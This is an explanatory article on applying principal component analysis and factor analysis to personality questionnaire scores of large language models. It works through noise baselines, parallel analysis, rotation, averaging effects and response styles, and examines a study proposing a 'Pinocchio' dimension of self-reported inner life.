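# Principal component analysis of language model personality scores: do a few factors summarise how models differ?

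## The question, the data and the basic method

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method for condensing many measurements of the same cases into a few new ones. Researchers have begun to use it on the personality scores of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They give every model the same questionnaires, or record how every model behaves. They then give each model a score for each trait, such as extraversion or caution, based on its answers or behaviour, and use PCA to look for a few dimensions along which the models differ.

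Scoring fifty models on 45 traits produces 2,250 numbers, too many to keep in mind when comparing models. The first question is whether two or three numbers per model could replace them without much loss. If so, the harder question is what those numbers measure. They may describe stable properties of the models, but they may equally describe the questionnaires, or a habit of answering that appears whatever the question is about.

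### The table of scores

The data are a table with one row per model and one column per score. In the invented example below, each score is an average of answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Caution | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.1 | ... |
| Model B | 2.9 | 4.6 | 4.2 | ... |
| Model C | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 | ... |
| ... | ... | ... | ... | ... |

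*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) provides a real table of this kind. Every model answered the same battery of questionnaires, which covers personality, emotion regulation, cognitive style, values, dealings with other people and well-being. Each request contained one question and its response scale, and the model had to reply with a single whole number. The researchers then calculated a weighted sum of each model's answers to each questionnaire, which produced a table with 50 rows and 45 columns. All of these scores are self-reported, meaning that they are based on a model's answers about itself rather than on its behaviour.

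The scores in such a table can vary in two ways. If Model A answers the extraversion questions five times, it may score 3.6, 3.9, 3.8, 4.0 and 3.7, because models usually pick their words with some randomness. This spread is within-model variation, and changes in the wording of the prompt add to it. Between-model variation is the difference between models' averages, such as 3.8 for Model A over the five runs and 2.9 for Model B. Averaging over runs reduces only the within-model variation. If W is the within-model variance of one run and B is the between-model variance, scores averaged over k independent runs have a variance of B + W/k.

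Plisiecki and colleagues deliberately kept some randomness in the answers by using the default temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. They reasoned that independent noise weakens correlations, so any shared structure that remains is, if anything, understated. This is true of independent noise, but a prompt wording that pushes only some models towards high answers on all questions would strengthen the correlations.

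A common error, according to *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin's (2027) review of psychological research on language models, is to treat 1,000 completions from a single model as 1,000 independent participants. This makes the confidence intervals far too narrow. Also, when every row of the table comes from one model, the components describe how that model's answers vary, and they need not resemble the dimensions on which different models differ.

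### The Big Five, and why anyone tried this on models

Psychologists began using this method to study ordinary vocabulary. According to the lexical hypothesis, the personality differences that matter to a group of people end up as words in its language. A researcher who collects trait words ("talkative", "careless", "moody") and asks many people to rate themselves on each should therefore cover most of what matters. The ratings overlap heavily, since people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outgoing and to deny being reserved. Psychologists used PCA and its close relative factor analysis to reduce the overlapping ratings to five broad dimensions: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. According to a 2019 article on the psychology blog Replication Index, they settled on these "Big Five" in the 1980s. They then developed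 questionnaires to measure the dimensions. An extraversion scale, for instance, adds up the answers to "talkative", "sociable" and, with the scoring reversed, "reserved".

Language models read and write text, so researchers can give them the same questionnaires that people take. Psychologists had reduced a long list of trait words for people to five dimensions, and researchers hoped that a long list of scores for models might also reduce to a few.

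The Big Five summarise how people differ, but models may not differ along the same dimensions. Lin points out that changing the respondent changes what a score could mean, so evidence gathered on humans does not automatically apply to models. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs* makes a related objection to the habit of computing a model's extraversion score and doing no further analysis.

The 2024 paper starts from the observation that adding up a model's answers to the extraversion questions assumes that those answers correlate across models, as they do across people. Testing this assumption requires measuring those correlations.

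### From correlations to components

The analysis begins by standardising the scores to put them on a common scale. Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues (2023), in *Principal component analysis*, a primer on the method, use a table of 149 countries with five indicators: social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom to make life choices, generosity and perceived corruption. Life expectancy is measured in years and most of the others between 0 and 1, so life expectancy would dominate the results without standardising. To standardise a column, one subtracts its mean from each value and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the column a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If extraversion averages 3.2 over all models with a standard deviation of 0.4, Model A's score of 3.8 becomes 1.5. The drawback is that a score on which models barely differ then counts as much as one on which they differ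 widely.

Next comes the correlation matrix R, a square table that holds the correlation of every score with every other and has 1s down its diagonal. The first principal component is a weighted sum of the standardised scores z,

c = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + ... + aₚzₚ,

with the weights chosen so that c varies as much as possible from model to model. Bigger weights would inflate that variance without limit, so the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive the solution: the best weights form an eigenvector of R, a list of numbers a that R merely multiplies by a constant, Ra = λa. The constant λ is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the component. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variance while staying uncorrelated with the first, and so on, up to as many components as there are scores.

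A model's component score is the value of c for that model. A loading measures how strongly a personality score is tied to the component. Jolliffe and Cadima use the word for the weights, but some software multiplies each weight by √λ, which turns it into the correlation between the personality score and the component. Readers comparing two papers need to check which definition each one uses.

Variance explained follows from simple bookkeeping. Each standardised score brings a variance of 1, so p scores bring a total of p, and a component with eigenvalue λ accounts for λ/p of it. For the 149 countries the first component is

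0.538 × social support + 0.563 × life expectancy + 0.498 × freedom − 0.004 × generosity − 0.381 × corruption,

and it explains 47.0% of the total variance. Generosity has practically no part in it. A country's position on the first component is thus a fair guide to its life expectancy and no guide at all to its generosity, which dominates the second component (a further 24.5%). An overall percentage can hide a good deal of unevenness of this kind.

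### Three scores, worked through

Suppose a battery yields three scores, for warmth, curiosity and calm, and each pair correlates at 0.5 across models. The correlation matrix then has 1s on the diagonal and 0.5 everywhere else. Multiplying it by equal weights, (1, 1, 1), gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 in each row. The weights have doubled, so 2 is an eigenvalue. Multiplying it by a contrast between warmth and curiosity, (1, −1, 0), gives (0.5, −0.5, 0), which is half the original weights. The contrast of calm with the other two, (1, 1, −2), is also halved, so the other two eigenvalues are both 0.5. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always add up to the number of scores, here 3, so the first component explains 2/3 of the variance, or 67%.

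The three equal weights are each 1/√3, about 0.577, so that their squares add up to 1. A model with standardised scores of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6 gets a component score of 0.577 × 3.0, or 1.73. Each score's correlation with the component is 0.577 × √2, about 0.82.

In *Tutorial on principal component analysis, with applications in R*, van Elst (2021) analyses the height, mass and age of 187 women and gets eigenvalues of 1.74, 0.88 and 0.38. Height and mass are correlated with each other but only weakly with age, so the first component explains 58% of the variance and the second still explains 29%.

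The example generalises. When p scores all correlate at the same positive value r, the first eigenvalue is

λ₁ = 1 + (p − 1)r,

and each of the others is 1 − r. *A Geometric Perspective on the Power of Principal Component Association Tests* (2017) gives this result and adds a warning for anyone keen to interpret the smaller components: with three or more scores there are infinitely many equally good ways to choose them. In the example, the contrast of warmth with curiosity has no better claim to be "the second component" than a contrast of warmth with calm.

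Dividing λ₁ by p gives the share of variance that the first component explains:

| Correlation between every pair | 3 scores | 10 scores | 45 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 46.7% | 28.0% | 21.8% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 55.0% | 51.1% |
| 0.8 | 86.7% | 82.0% | 80.4% |

The same percentage of variance can reflect weaker or stronger correlations, depending on the number of scores. With three scores, correlations of only 0.2 give a first component that explains 47% of the variance. With 45 scores, the 47.1% that Plisiecki and colleagues report would require a uniform correlation of about 0.46. Actual correlations are never uniform, but using their average as r in the formula gives a minimum for the first eigenvalue. The first component explains some variance even when the scores are uncorrelated, and chance increases that amount in a finite sample, so researchers compare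 their components with those of random data.

### Reversed scales

Many scales could as well run the other way. Suppose the researcher scores the third trait as "anxiety" instead of "calm", so that every value changes sign. Its correlations with warmth and curiosity go from 0.5 to −0.5. The weights (1, 1, −1) now do what (1, 1, 1) did before: the first row gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, the third gives −0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −2, and the eigenvalue is still 2. The other two remain at 0.5. Reversing a scale flips the sign of its loading and leaves the eigenvalues, and with them the variance explained, exactly where they were. (The minimum from the average correlation is only informative once the scales point the same way.)

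The direction of a whole component is arbitrary too. In van Elst's output, height and mass have weights of −0.65 and −0.66, so taller, heavier women get lower scores. Multiplying every weight by −1 would give them higher scores, but the component would carry the same information. A language model's high score on a component therefore can't be interpreted without reading the loadings.

### How factor analysis differs

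PCA makes a summary. Factor analysis makes a claim about where the correlations came from: it assumes an unobserved variable, the factor, that pushes several scores up or down together, and it gives each score some variance of its own that the factor does not touch. With one factor f, the model for score j is

zⱼ = lⱼf + eⱼ,

where lⱼ is the loading and eⱼ the part peculiar to that score, measurement error included. The correlation between two scores is then the product of their loadings.

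In the three-score example every correlation is 0.5, so each loading must be √0.5, about 0.71. The factor accounts for half the variance of each score, and the other half is unique to that score. Factor analysis therefore gives 50%, whereas PCA gave 67% from the same data. The figures differ because PCA uses the total variance of the scores, while factor analysis uses only the variance they share. *From raw data to a score*, a comparison of ways to build composite scores, draws the same distinction. For p scores that all correlate at r, the difference is (1 − r)/p. When r is 0.5, that is 17 percentage points with three scores and about one point with 45, so in a large battery the choice of method often matters less than the dispute over it might suggest.

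The choice between PCA and factor analysis matters more for what one can conclude. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects to PCA-based estimates of model capabilities because they don't account for measurement error, so the quirks of particular tests end up in the estimates. However, a factor is a hypothesis, and a good fit does not prove that anything inside the models corresponds to it. Published work mixes the two methods freely. Within a questionnaire, Plisiecki and colleagues used factor analysis when the number of models with complete answers exceeded the number of questions, and PCA otherwise. They ran PCA on the final table of 45 scores.

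### What can go wrong with a score

Neither method can tell good scores from bad ones, and psychologists have a set of terms for the ways in which scores go bad.

Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are across questions or repetitions. An answer has low reliability if a model rates "I start conversations" at 5 today and at 2 tomorrow, or at 2 when the response options are labelled with letters instead of numbers. Low reliability limits how strongly a measure can correlate with anything else. Lin calculates that a measure with a reliability of 0.40 cannot be expected to have a correlation above √0.40, about 0.63, however close the true relationship is.

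Validity is how far a measure captures the property it is said to capture. A valid measure must be reliable, but a reliable measure may not be valid. For example, a model may agree with "I worry about the future" in all of a hundred runs. That answer is perfectly reliable, but it doesn't show whether the model has anything that could be called worry or has only absorbed a common way of talking.

Response styles are tendencies to answer in a certain way whatever the question is meant to measure. One is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Lin cites earlier experiments in which models agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Questionnaire designers word half the questions in the opposite direction so that agreeing with everything cancels out in the score.

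Without that precaution, acquiescence can produce a component by itself. Suppose three uncorrelated traits each have a variance of 1 across models, and all three scores also include the same independent tendency to agree, with a variance of 1. Each score then has a variance of 2 and each pair has a covariance of 1, so every correlation is 0.5. This is the correlation matrix from the worked example, with eigenvalues of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 and a first component that explains 67% of the variance. A real trait common to all three scores could produce the same matrix, so the correlations alone can't distinguish the two cases.

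Social desirability is the tendency to choose answers that make the respondent look good, such as denying "I insult people" and affirming "I love to help others". Balanced wording does not remove it, because a respondent with this tendency will agree with the flattering half of the statements and disagree with the rest.

Psychologists have already argued about this in research on people. PCA had produced five uncorrelated dimensions, but the questionnaire scales built from them correlated. For one 100-question inventory, the blog Replication Index gives an average correlation among the five scales of about 0.17 once neuroticism is reversed. That is enough for the first component to explain at least 34% of the variance, compared with 20% if the scales were unrelated. Some psychologists took such correlations as evidence of a general factor of personality, on which some people are calmer, kinder,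 more diligent and more sociable than others. Replication Index attributes the correlations mostly to flattering self-description. Its main evidence is a 2006 study by the psychologist Colin DeYoung that compared people's ratings of themselves with ratings by others who knew them. The general factor appeared in how people saw themselves, but the other raters did not share that view.

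## What a share of variance explained can and cannot show

In Plisiecki and colleagues' battery, the first component explains 47.1% of the variance in 45 questionnaire scores. This figure means little unless it is compared with the result of the same analysis on random numbers. It also depends on how the researchers built the scores and which models they picked, and either choice can change it by tens of percentage points.

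### Random numbers also have a first component

Suppose ten models receive random scores on ten traits. With infinitely many such models, no two traits would correlate and all ten eigenvalues would be 1. With only ten, some traits correlate by chance, and PCA picks up these correlations because its first component is the weighted sum of traits with the greatest variance. Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* lists the eigenvalues of a typical random sample of this size. They run from 0.003 to 3.07, and the largest makes up 41% of the total, even though the underlying variables are uncorrelated.

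For n models and p scores, the largest eigenvalue of pure noise is approximately

(1 + √(p/n))²,

and dividing by p turns this into a share of the variance. The formula becomes exact only as the table grows without limit, and for small tables it usually runs high. With ten models and ten scores it gives 4, whereas three further random samples in Johnstone's paper have largest eigenvalues of 2.91, 3.40 and 3.50. It is not a hard ceiling either, since noise in a table of this size still exceeds 4.25 about 6% of the time. Johnstone also gives a more accurate version for small tables, which produces the last column below.

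| Models | Scores | First component of pure noise, simple formula | With the small-table correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 8.4% | about 8% |
| 25 | 5 | 42% | about 34% |
| 10 | 45 | 22% | about 20% |
| 25 | 240 | 7.0% | about 7% |

A share of 47% is far more than chance would produce for 50 unrelated models with 45 scores each. But with the Big Five scores of 25 models, noise alone gives the first component about a third of the variance, so a share of 40% would be weak evidence of a real pattern.

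When there are many scores, even weak correlations can also produce a component that stands out from noise. According to Johnstone, a real component begins to stand out once its true eigenvalue exceeds roughly 1 + √(p/n), where p is the number of scores and n is the number of models. For 45 scores and 50 models, it is enough for every pair of scores to correlate at about 0.02. Components that stand out also appear to explain more variance than they really do. If every pair of the 45 scores correlated at 0.1, the first component would truly explain 12% of the variance, but in a sample of 50 models it would typically appear to explain about 14%. This bias becomes negligible for large components.

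### Fewer models than questions

Two models differ along a single line, however many questions they answer, so one component explains 100% of the variance between them. Three models lie in a plane and need at most two components. In general, n models need at most n − 1 components, because subtracting the mean from each column removes one dimension.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, analysed 240 questions. With only 25 models, a table of their average answers has at most 24 principal components. Together these account for all the variance, so each explains at least 4.2% on average, even if the answers are random. The correlation matrix of the questions in such a table also has no inverse, which several standard factor-analysis procedures require.

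### How many components to keep

A popular rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because each standardised score has a variance of 1 and a component with less than that summarises less than a single score does. But chance alone can produce eigenvalues above 1. In Johnstone's random sample of ten, three eigenvalues exceed 1. With 25 models and 240 questions, the eigenvalues of random data lie between about 4 and 17, so the rule would keep all 24 components.

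Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, compares each eigenvalue with the eigenvalues expected by chance. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, studies a widely used version in which the researcher shuffles each column of the table separately. Model A might then have Model F's extraversion score and Model K's caution score. Each column keeps its mean and spread, but any remaining correlation between columns is accidental. The researcher shuffles the table many times and computes the eigenvalues each time. If the real first eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled first eigenvalues, the researcher keeps the first component. The researcher then compares the second eigenvalue with the shuffled second ones, and so on until a component fails the test.

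Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, used the same 95% threshold but generated 500 tables of random numbers instead of shuffling. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a 2026 analysis of capability benchmarks, found a second eigenvalue of 1.49 in a set of six benchmarks. The eigenvalue-above-one rule would keep that component, but parallel analysis drops it because it requires an eigenvalue of 1.92.

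Parallel analysis does well in simulations where the true number of factors is known. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) cites a 1986 comparison of five methods that found it consistently accurate, with overestimates making up about 65% of its errors. But it can go badly wrong. In Contreras's study, it suggested 19 small factors that seemed to reflect how the questions were asked, and the final analysis kept five.

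Setting thresholds by shuffling the scores can also miss real factors, a problem Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. Suppose one large factor accounts for half the variance of every score, leaving noise with a variance of 0.5 per score. Shuffling breaks up the correlations but leaves the full variance of 1 in each column, so the thresholds for the second and later components are about twice as high as they should be. To correct this, Dobriban and Owen subtract the estimated contribution of the first factor and test what is left. In their simulations this found more of the hidden factors, but the number of factors selected varied more from sample to sample.

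Small factors can disappear even without shadowing. Johnstone describes a simulation of stock returns with four independent factors, calibrated to the New York Stock Exchange. With 80 time periods and between 50 and 200 stocks, only the dominant market factor could be recovered, and the other three could not be distinguished from noise. Studies of language models often have fewer than 80 models, so finding only one component in such a study is weak evidence that the models differ in only one way.

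### Rotation

After choosing the number of factors, researchers usually rotate them. One can picture each score as a point on a map, with its loadings on two factors as coordinates. Turning the axes changes the coordinates but leaves the points where they are. A rotated solution therefore fits the data exactly as well as the original, and the factors together explain as much variance as before. The share belonging to each factor can change a great deal, as in this invented example:

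| | Factor 1, unrotated | Factor 2, unrotated | Factor 1, rotated | Factor 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Kindness | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Caution | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Planning | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Share of variance | 49% | 25% | 37% | 37% |

A reader could conclude from the unrotated columns that models differ mainly on one general dimension, or from the rotated columns that they differ on two equally important dimensions, one social and one to do with care. Both solutions explain 74% of the variance, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

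The rotation in the example is varimax, which Zhao and colleagues used. It keeps the axes at right angles and looks for the turn that makes each factor's squared loadings vary as much as possible, so that every factor has some large loadings and some near zero. For p scores with loadings b, it maximises

(1/p) Σ b⁴ − ((1/p) Σ b²)²,

added up over the factors. A general factor with equal loadings on everything contributes zero to this sum, so varimax tends to break such a factor up. The absence of a general factor from a varimax solution is thus no evidence against one.

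Oblimin, which Contreras used, lets the factors correlate instead of keeping them at right angles. In the example, warmth and kindness could load 0.86 on the first factor and 0 on the second, while caution and planning load 0 on the first and 0.86 on the second. The two factors would correlate at 0.32. This is the simplest description of the four scores, but because correlated factors overlap, there is no longer a unique way to divide the 74% between them.

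### The effect of averaging

Averaging questions before running PCA can multiply the share of variance that the first component explains. Suppose a battery has 45 questionnaires of 30 questions each, and every pair of questions correlates at 0.2, whether or not the two come from the same questionnaire. PCA on the 1,350 single questions gives a first component that explains about 20% of the variance.

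Now suppose the researcher averages the 30 questions in each questionnaire. What the questions have in common survives averaging, while what is peculiar to each of them largely cancels out. If m questions go into each average and every pair of questions correlates at r, two averages correlate at

mr / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With m = 30 and r = 0.2 this is 6/6.8, or about 0.88, so the first component of the 45 averages explains about 88% of their variance. The models have the same common tendency as before, and only the table is different.

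| Correlation between every two questions | Single questions | Averages of 10 | Averages of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | 25% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 54% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 72% | 88% |

The top row is the most worrying because a correlation of 0.03 between two questions is too small to notice, yet after averaging it can produce a first component that explains half the variance.

Real questionnaires are less extreme, because questions on the same trait should correlate more with one another than with the rest. Suppose questions correlate at 0.4 within a questionnaire and at 0.2 across questionnaires. The averages then correlate at 6/12.6, or 0.48, and the first component explains 49%. Adding more questions would change little, since the correlation between averages can't rise above 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The share is useful in this case because it shows that questions from different questionnaires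 correlate about half as strongly as questions from the same one.

Averaging removes random error, so researchers who want to know how models rank on a common tendency should do it. But it is a mistake to compare percentages of variance explained from tables built in different ways. A study that reports 20% for single questions and one that reports 88% for questionnaire averages may have found the same thing.

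### Which models are in the sample

The noise figures above assume that the models are independent cases, but models from one developer share training data and methods, so they are not. In the extreme case, 50 models might consist of ten groups of five identical models. With 45 scores, the first component would then explain about 20% of the variance by chance alone, instead of 8%. Real models from one developer differ, so the right figure for a real sample lies between the two. Contreras acknowledges that 25 models from 17 developers amount to fewer than 25 independent cases. Kearns describes an earlier study of a public leaderboard, which cut its sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

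Entering repeated runs as separate rows causes the same problem on a larger scale. If 25 models each answer 240 questions 15 times, the table has 375 rows, and the formula gives 3.2 as the largest noise eigenvalue. The correct figure for accidental differences between 25 models is about 17, so an accidental pattern with an eigenvalue of 10 would wrongly appear to be far above the noise.

The mix of models matters too, even if they are all independent. Imagine a sample that is half old and half new models. Within each half, no two scores correlate and every score has a standard deviation of 1, but the new models average d points higher on everything. Across the whole sample, each pair of scores then correlates at

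r = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4).

A one-point gap between old and new models makes the scores correlate at 0.2, and a two-point gap makes them correlate at 0.5. With 45 scores, the first component would explain 22% of the variance in the first case and 51% in the second. It would mostly separate old models from new ones, and would not help distinguish models of the same generation.

When a sample mixes small and large models, differences in size can account for part of the first component. Kearns studied the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks, which correlated at 0.64 on average. Removing the part of each score that model size predicts lowered the average correlation to 0.48 and the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34, so size explained only part of the common dimension. Behaviour scores can also vary with release date. In the data of Zhao and colleagues, newer models tended to score lower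 on a factor for cooperative, polite language, which had a correlation of −0.68 with release date.

Whether to remove such influences depends on the question. If larger models are more cautious, a component that reflects size describes a true difference between models, and removing size would remove part of that difference. But anyone claiming that models have a general disposition needs to show that the component still appears among models of similar size and age, because otherwise release date would explain the component just as well.

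Selection can also weaken the correlations between traits. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. If every released model was trained in politeness the same way, politeness will hardly vary in the sample, and its correlations with other traits will be weak even if those traits are closely linked in unreleased models.

### A common factor without a common trait

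Response styles are harder to deal with because no choice of models removes them. Write model i's answer to question j as

xᵢⱼ = tᵢⱼ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where t is the trait that the question should measure, a is the model's tendency to give high answers to any question, and e is random error. Assume that the traits behind different questions are unrelated, and that t, a and e are independent of one another. The only thing that two questions share is then a, so their covariance is the variance of a, and their correlation is

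r = Var(a) / (Var(t) + Var(a) + Var(e)).

This is the one-factor model from the previous section, in which a is the factor and t + e is the part specific to each question. Factor analysis will fit it perfectly and yield a single common factor, although the questions share no trait.

Even a weak style can produce a large first component. If a makes up 3% of the variance of each answer, every pair of questions correlates at 0.03. With 45 questionnaires that each average 30 questions, the table above shows that the first component would then explain 49% of the variance. This is close to a worst case, since it assumes that the questions in a questionnaire have nothing else in common. If they correlate at 0.2, the same style produces a first component that explains only about 15%.

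Reverse-worded questions cancel acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, out of a questionnaire's average. They also make it visible in the loadings of single questions. Before the researcher reverses the scores on these questions, a real trait gives "I am outgoing" and "I am reserved" loadings of opposite sign, while acquiescence gives both the same sign.

Balanced wording does not remove the effect of social desirability, which enters the equation as dⱼaᵢ, where dⱼ is how flattering a high score on question j is and aᵢ is how strongly model i tends to give flattering answers. Because dⱼ is mathematically the same as any other loading, no further analysis of the same correlations can separate this response style from a real disposition.

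### Checks that help

One can check a factor by splitting the data in half and seeing whether both halves produce it, but what this tests depends on how the data are split. Contreras compared runs 1 to 15 with runs 16 to 30 of the same models, which tests whether the factors come from randomness in the answers. It can't show that a different set of models would produce the same factors. Testing that requires splitting the models, which is difficult with only 25. Splitting the questions tests whether the factor depends on a few peculiar items.

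To compare the halves, researchers often use the congruence coefficient, the cosine similarity of the two sets of loadings a and b:

φ = Σ aⱼbⱼ / √(Σ aⱼ² × Σ bⱼ²).

By convention, two factors are considered equivalent if φ is at least 0.95. When all the loadings are positive, φ can reach this threshold even if the pattern of loadings differs between the halves. Suppose four scores have loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6 in one half and 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8 in the other. The scores with the highest loadings in one half have the lowest in the other, yet φ is 0.96. For a general first component, a high congruence may therefore show only that all the scores correlate positively with each other in both halves.

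Leaving out one developer at a time shows whether a factor depends on a single family of models. Contreras did this for all 17 developers. Most factors barely changed, but the congruence of the verbosity factor fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models. A factor that vanishes when one developer is left out may still correctly describe how that developer's models differ from the rest.

Withholding some questions tests whether the components predict anything beyond the data that produced them. Kearns withheld each of the 19 reasoning tasks in turn and computed five components from the other 18. He fitted their relationship to the withheld task on the lowest 80% of scores and then predicted the rest. The average squared error was 1.47, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone, so the components contained information beyond size. In a personality questionnaire, if the withheld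 questions use the same answer scale as the others, a response style will help to predict them just as a trait would.

Outside criteria, such as people's ratings of what the models do, avoid this problem because they measure the models in a different way. The criterion has to be reliable enough for a weak correlation to be informative, and it should not share the questionnaire's biases. Factors that pass the internal checks may still correlate weakly with an outside criterion. The five factors that Contreras found had a congruence of at least 0.957 between the two sets of runs, but their average correlation with human ratings of the same models' behaviour was only 0.09.

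## Human questionnaires given to many models

The 47.1% used as an example so far comes from a table of 50 models and 45 questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. Plisiecki and colleagues published the study in May 2026 as *The Pinocchio Dimension* and later revised and retitled it. They wanted to know what these questionnaires measure in models, if not the human traits they were designed for. They concluded that models differ mainly in how readily they claim an inner life. The component is much too large to be due to chance, but its meaning is less certain. Some of the evidence could equally be explained by some models giving more flattering answers than others.

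### The battery and the three framings

The battery has 45 questionnaires with 1,411 questions in total. The shortest questionnaires have five questions, and the longest, the HEXACO personality inventory, has 100. Every questionnaire gets the same weight in the final analysis, so the choice of topics could affect the result. Four of the questionnaires deal with inner speech or mental imagery, and a battery with four on humour and none on inner speech might well have a different first component.

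The models came from 16 developers and ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.7. They gave 206,659 usable answers and 18,221 that the researchers could not read as numbers. Each model answered each question roughly once in each framing, so the scores are not averages over repeated runs.

Each model received the questions in three framings. In the neutral framing, it was told only that it was completing a psychometric questionnaire. In the human-simulation framing, it was told to answer as a typical person would. In the functional-analogue framing, it was told to answer as a language model, about whatever in its own processing corresponds to the subject of the question.

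The main results come from the neutral framing, which does not specify who the respondent is. Given the item "Nausea or upset stomach", one model may answer as software and report none, while another answers as an imagined person and reports a little. Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge that the neutral prompt allows models to adopt a human role. Differences between models could therefore come from the roles they adopt as well as from their traits.

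### One score per questionnaire

Psychologists normally score a questionnaire with a key that assigns each question to a trait. Plisiecki and colleagues instead derived each question's weight from the models' answers. For each questionnaire, they looked for factors in the answers of the models that had answered every question, and used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They used a model's score on the first factor as its score for the whole questionnaire. They then filled the gaps in the resulting table with zeros, standardised the columns and ran PCA.

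Reducing each questionnaire to a single column gives short and long questionnaires equal influence, but it discards detail. The BFI-2, for example, measures the Big Five traits with 60 questions but contributes only one column, so the final table can't show whether models differ along those traits.

Keeping only one factor also favours the strongest pattern within each questionnaire. Suppose the answers to each of 45 questionnaires vary in two unrelated ways. One pattern is common to all the questionnaires and accounts for 30% of the variance in the answers. The other is specific to each questionnaire and accounts for 25%. If each summary keeps only the larger pattern, all 45 summaries measure the same thing. The first component of the final table then explains nearly 100% of the variance, although the common pattern accounts for only 30% of the variance in the answers. If the percentages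 were swapped, the 45 summaries would be unrelated, and the first component would explain little more than it does in random data.

### The size of the first component

The first component explains 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. The first five together explain 74.0%. For 32 of the 45 questionnaires, the absolute correlation with the first component is above 0.50. Across all 45, the squared correlation averages 0.471, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69.

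The pattern is strong in scores averaged over questions. Averaging magnifies weak correlations between single questions, so 47.1% overstates how well one number would predict a model's answer to a given question.

The models' scores on the component have a standard deviation of about 4.6 and span roughly 19 units. Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, scores highest, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scores lowest. Some developers' models tend to score high or low. Mistral's average 5.2 and Cohere's 4.0, whereas NVIDIA's average −4.3. Other developers' models vary widely, with OpenAI's seven ranging from −10.3 to 4.6 and xAI's four from −9.0 to 7.2. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro are nearly 12 units apart.

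Plisiecki and colleagues take these gaps between closely related models as a sign that post-training matters. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which a developer turns a system that only continues text into an assistant. The explanation is plausible, but related models can also differ in other ways, such as how long they reason before answering.

### What the questions at each end have in common

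Models with high scores on the component give higher ratings to "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" (a correlation of 0.82), "I am confused about how I feel" (0.80) and "I am always looking to find my life's purpose" (0.78). Plisiecki and colleagues named the dimension after Pinocchio, the puppet who wants to be a real boy. They interpret it as whether a model presents itself as a being with feelings, inner speech and mental images or declines to. They stress that a high score is not evidence of consciousness. The question with the highest correlation (0.83), "Once I've made up my mind other people can seldom change my opinion", fits their interpretation less well because it is about stubbornness.

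The low end is harder to explain. Nine of the 15 questions with the most negative correlations come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, which measure sensitivity to punishment and reward. In the first version of the paper, the researchers described this end as outward, behavioural reactivity. Some questions fit that description, such as "I often act on the spur of the moment" (−0.74). But "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit" (−0.70) is as much a claim about feelings as anything at the high end.

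Much of the contrast between experience and behaviour may come from how the answers are numbered. On the standard BIS/BAS form, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If the researchers used that numbering without reversing it, a negative correlation means that high-scoring models agree more with the statement. The models that call their emotions overwhelming would then also be the ones that say criticism hurts them.

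### Testing the Pinocchio reading

If the component is about inner experience, the wording of a question should predict how its answers correlate with the component. To test this, Plisiecki and colleagues represented each question by a weighted average of its words' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. A regression on these averages explained 6.9% of the variance in the questions' correlations with the component.

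A similar regression in the first version of the paper predicted each question's loading within its own questionnaire. Words such as "crying", "panicking" and "nauseous" were at one end, and "permitted" and "comply" at the other. The researchers expected this direction, but panic and nausea are unpleasant as well as inner experiences, so the result also fits a component about admitting to bad things. The regression leaves more than 90% of the differences in loading between questions unexplained. This may be partly because averages of word embeddings handle negation badly, giving nearly the same result for "I am calm" and "I am not calm".

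#### Disagreement in the neutral and human framings

The human-simulation framing provides another test. Most models have a similar idea of how a typical person answers, so they should agree when they simulate one. If they disagree on the same question in the neutral framing, the disagreement presumably comes from how they present themselves. The researchers measured this for each question with the ratio

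π = variance between models in the neutral framing / variance between models in the human-simulation framing.

The two questions with the highest ratios, "I think that most people like some aspects of my personality" (18.4) and "Is curious about many different things" (18.0), have little to do with inner experience. Some other questions with high ratios are clearly about it, such as one about hearing a voice in the "mind's ear" while reading (12.9).

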